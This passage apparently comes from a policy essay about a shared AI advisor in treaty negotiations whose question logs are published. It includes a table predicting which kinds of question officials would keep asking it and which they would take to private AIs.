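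Letting overseers read the logs in confidence may avoid some of these problems. In the fishing example, the government would mind much less if a committee of its own parliament read the question than if its rival did. If the harm from exposure fell from 6 to 1, even a private AI that was 90% as good would not be worth using. Forethought and OpenAI both favour limiting the audience in this way. But a confidential log can't reassure the other government, so it suits the oversight of leaders at home better than negotiations between rivals.

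### Which questions would stay and which would go?

The table shows where different kinds of question would probably end up if the record were published immediately and governments had reasonably good AIs of their own. It is based on the reasoning above, not on any test.

| Kind of question | What readers would learn | Where it would probably go |
|---|---|---|
| Translations, summaries and calculations | Very little | Stays |
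| Facts that both sides need to agree on, such as the size of a fish stock | That the asker wants to know the facts | Stays |
| The meaning of a draft clause, or how inspections might work | Which parts of the treaty concern the asker | Mostly stays |
| Questions with answers likely to support the asker's public position | An argument in the asker's favour | Stays, and may become more common |
| Basic questions that an expert should be able to answer | That the asker doesn't know | Leaves if officials' names appear, otherwise mostly stays |
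| The likely effects of a policy that the government has not announced | That the government is considering it | Leaves, or stays in disguise |
| The government's weaknesses or the smallest concession it would accept | Its negotiating plans | Leaves |
| How to break the law or evade the treaty | Evidence of wrongdoing | Leaves, or nobody asks |

The questions that stayed would still matter. Governments often need to settle facts before they can make a deal, and a source that both sides trusted would help. The advisor might also be asked many more questions meant to win an argument, and its record would then show each side's public case. Readers could learn something from that, but they would have to remember that the askers had chosen the questions with them in mind.

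Questions about unannounced policies are the hardest to predict, because exposure would be harmful but not disastrous. Officials would bring these questions back to the shared AI first if the record were published later or if private AIs were much worse, and would take them elsewhere first if their ministry got a better AI of its own. These changes would hardly affect where negotiators asked about the smallest concession they would accept, because exposure during talks could do more harm than any answer could do good.
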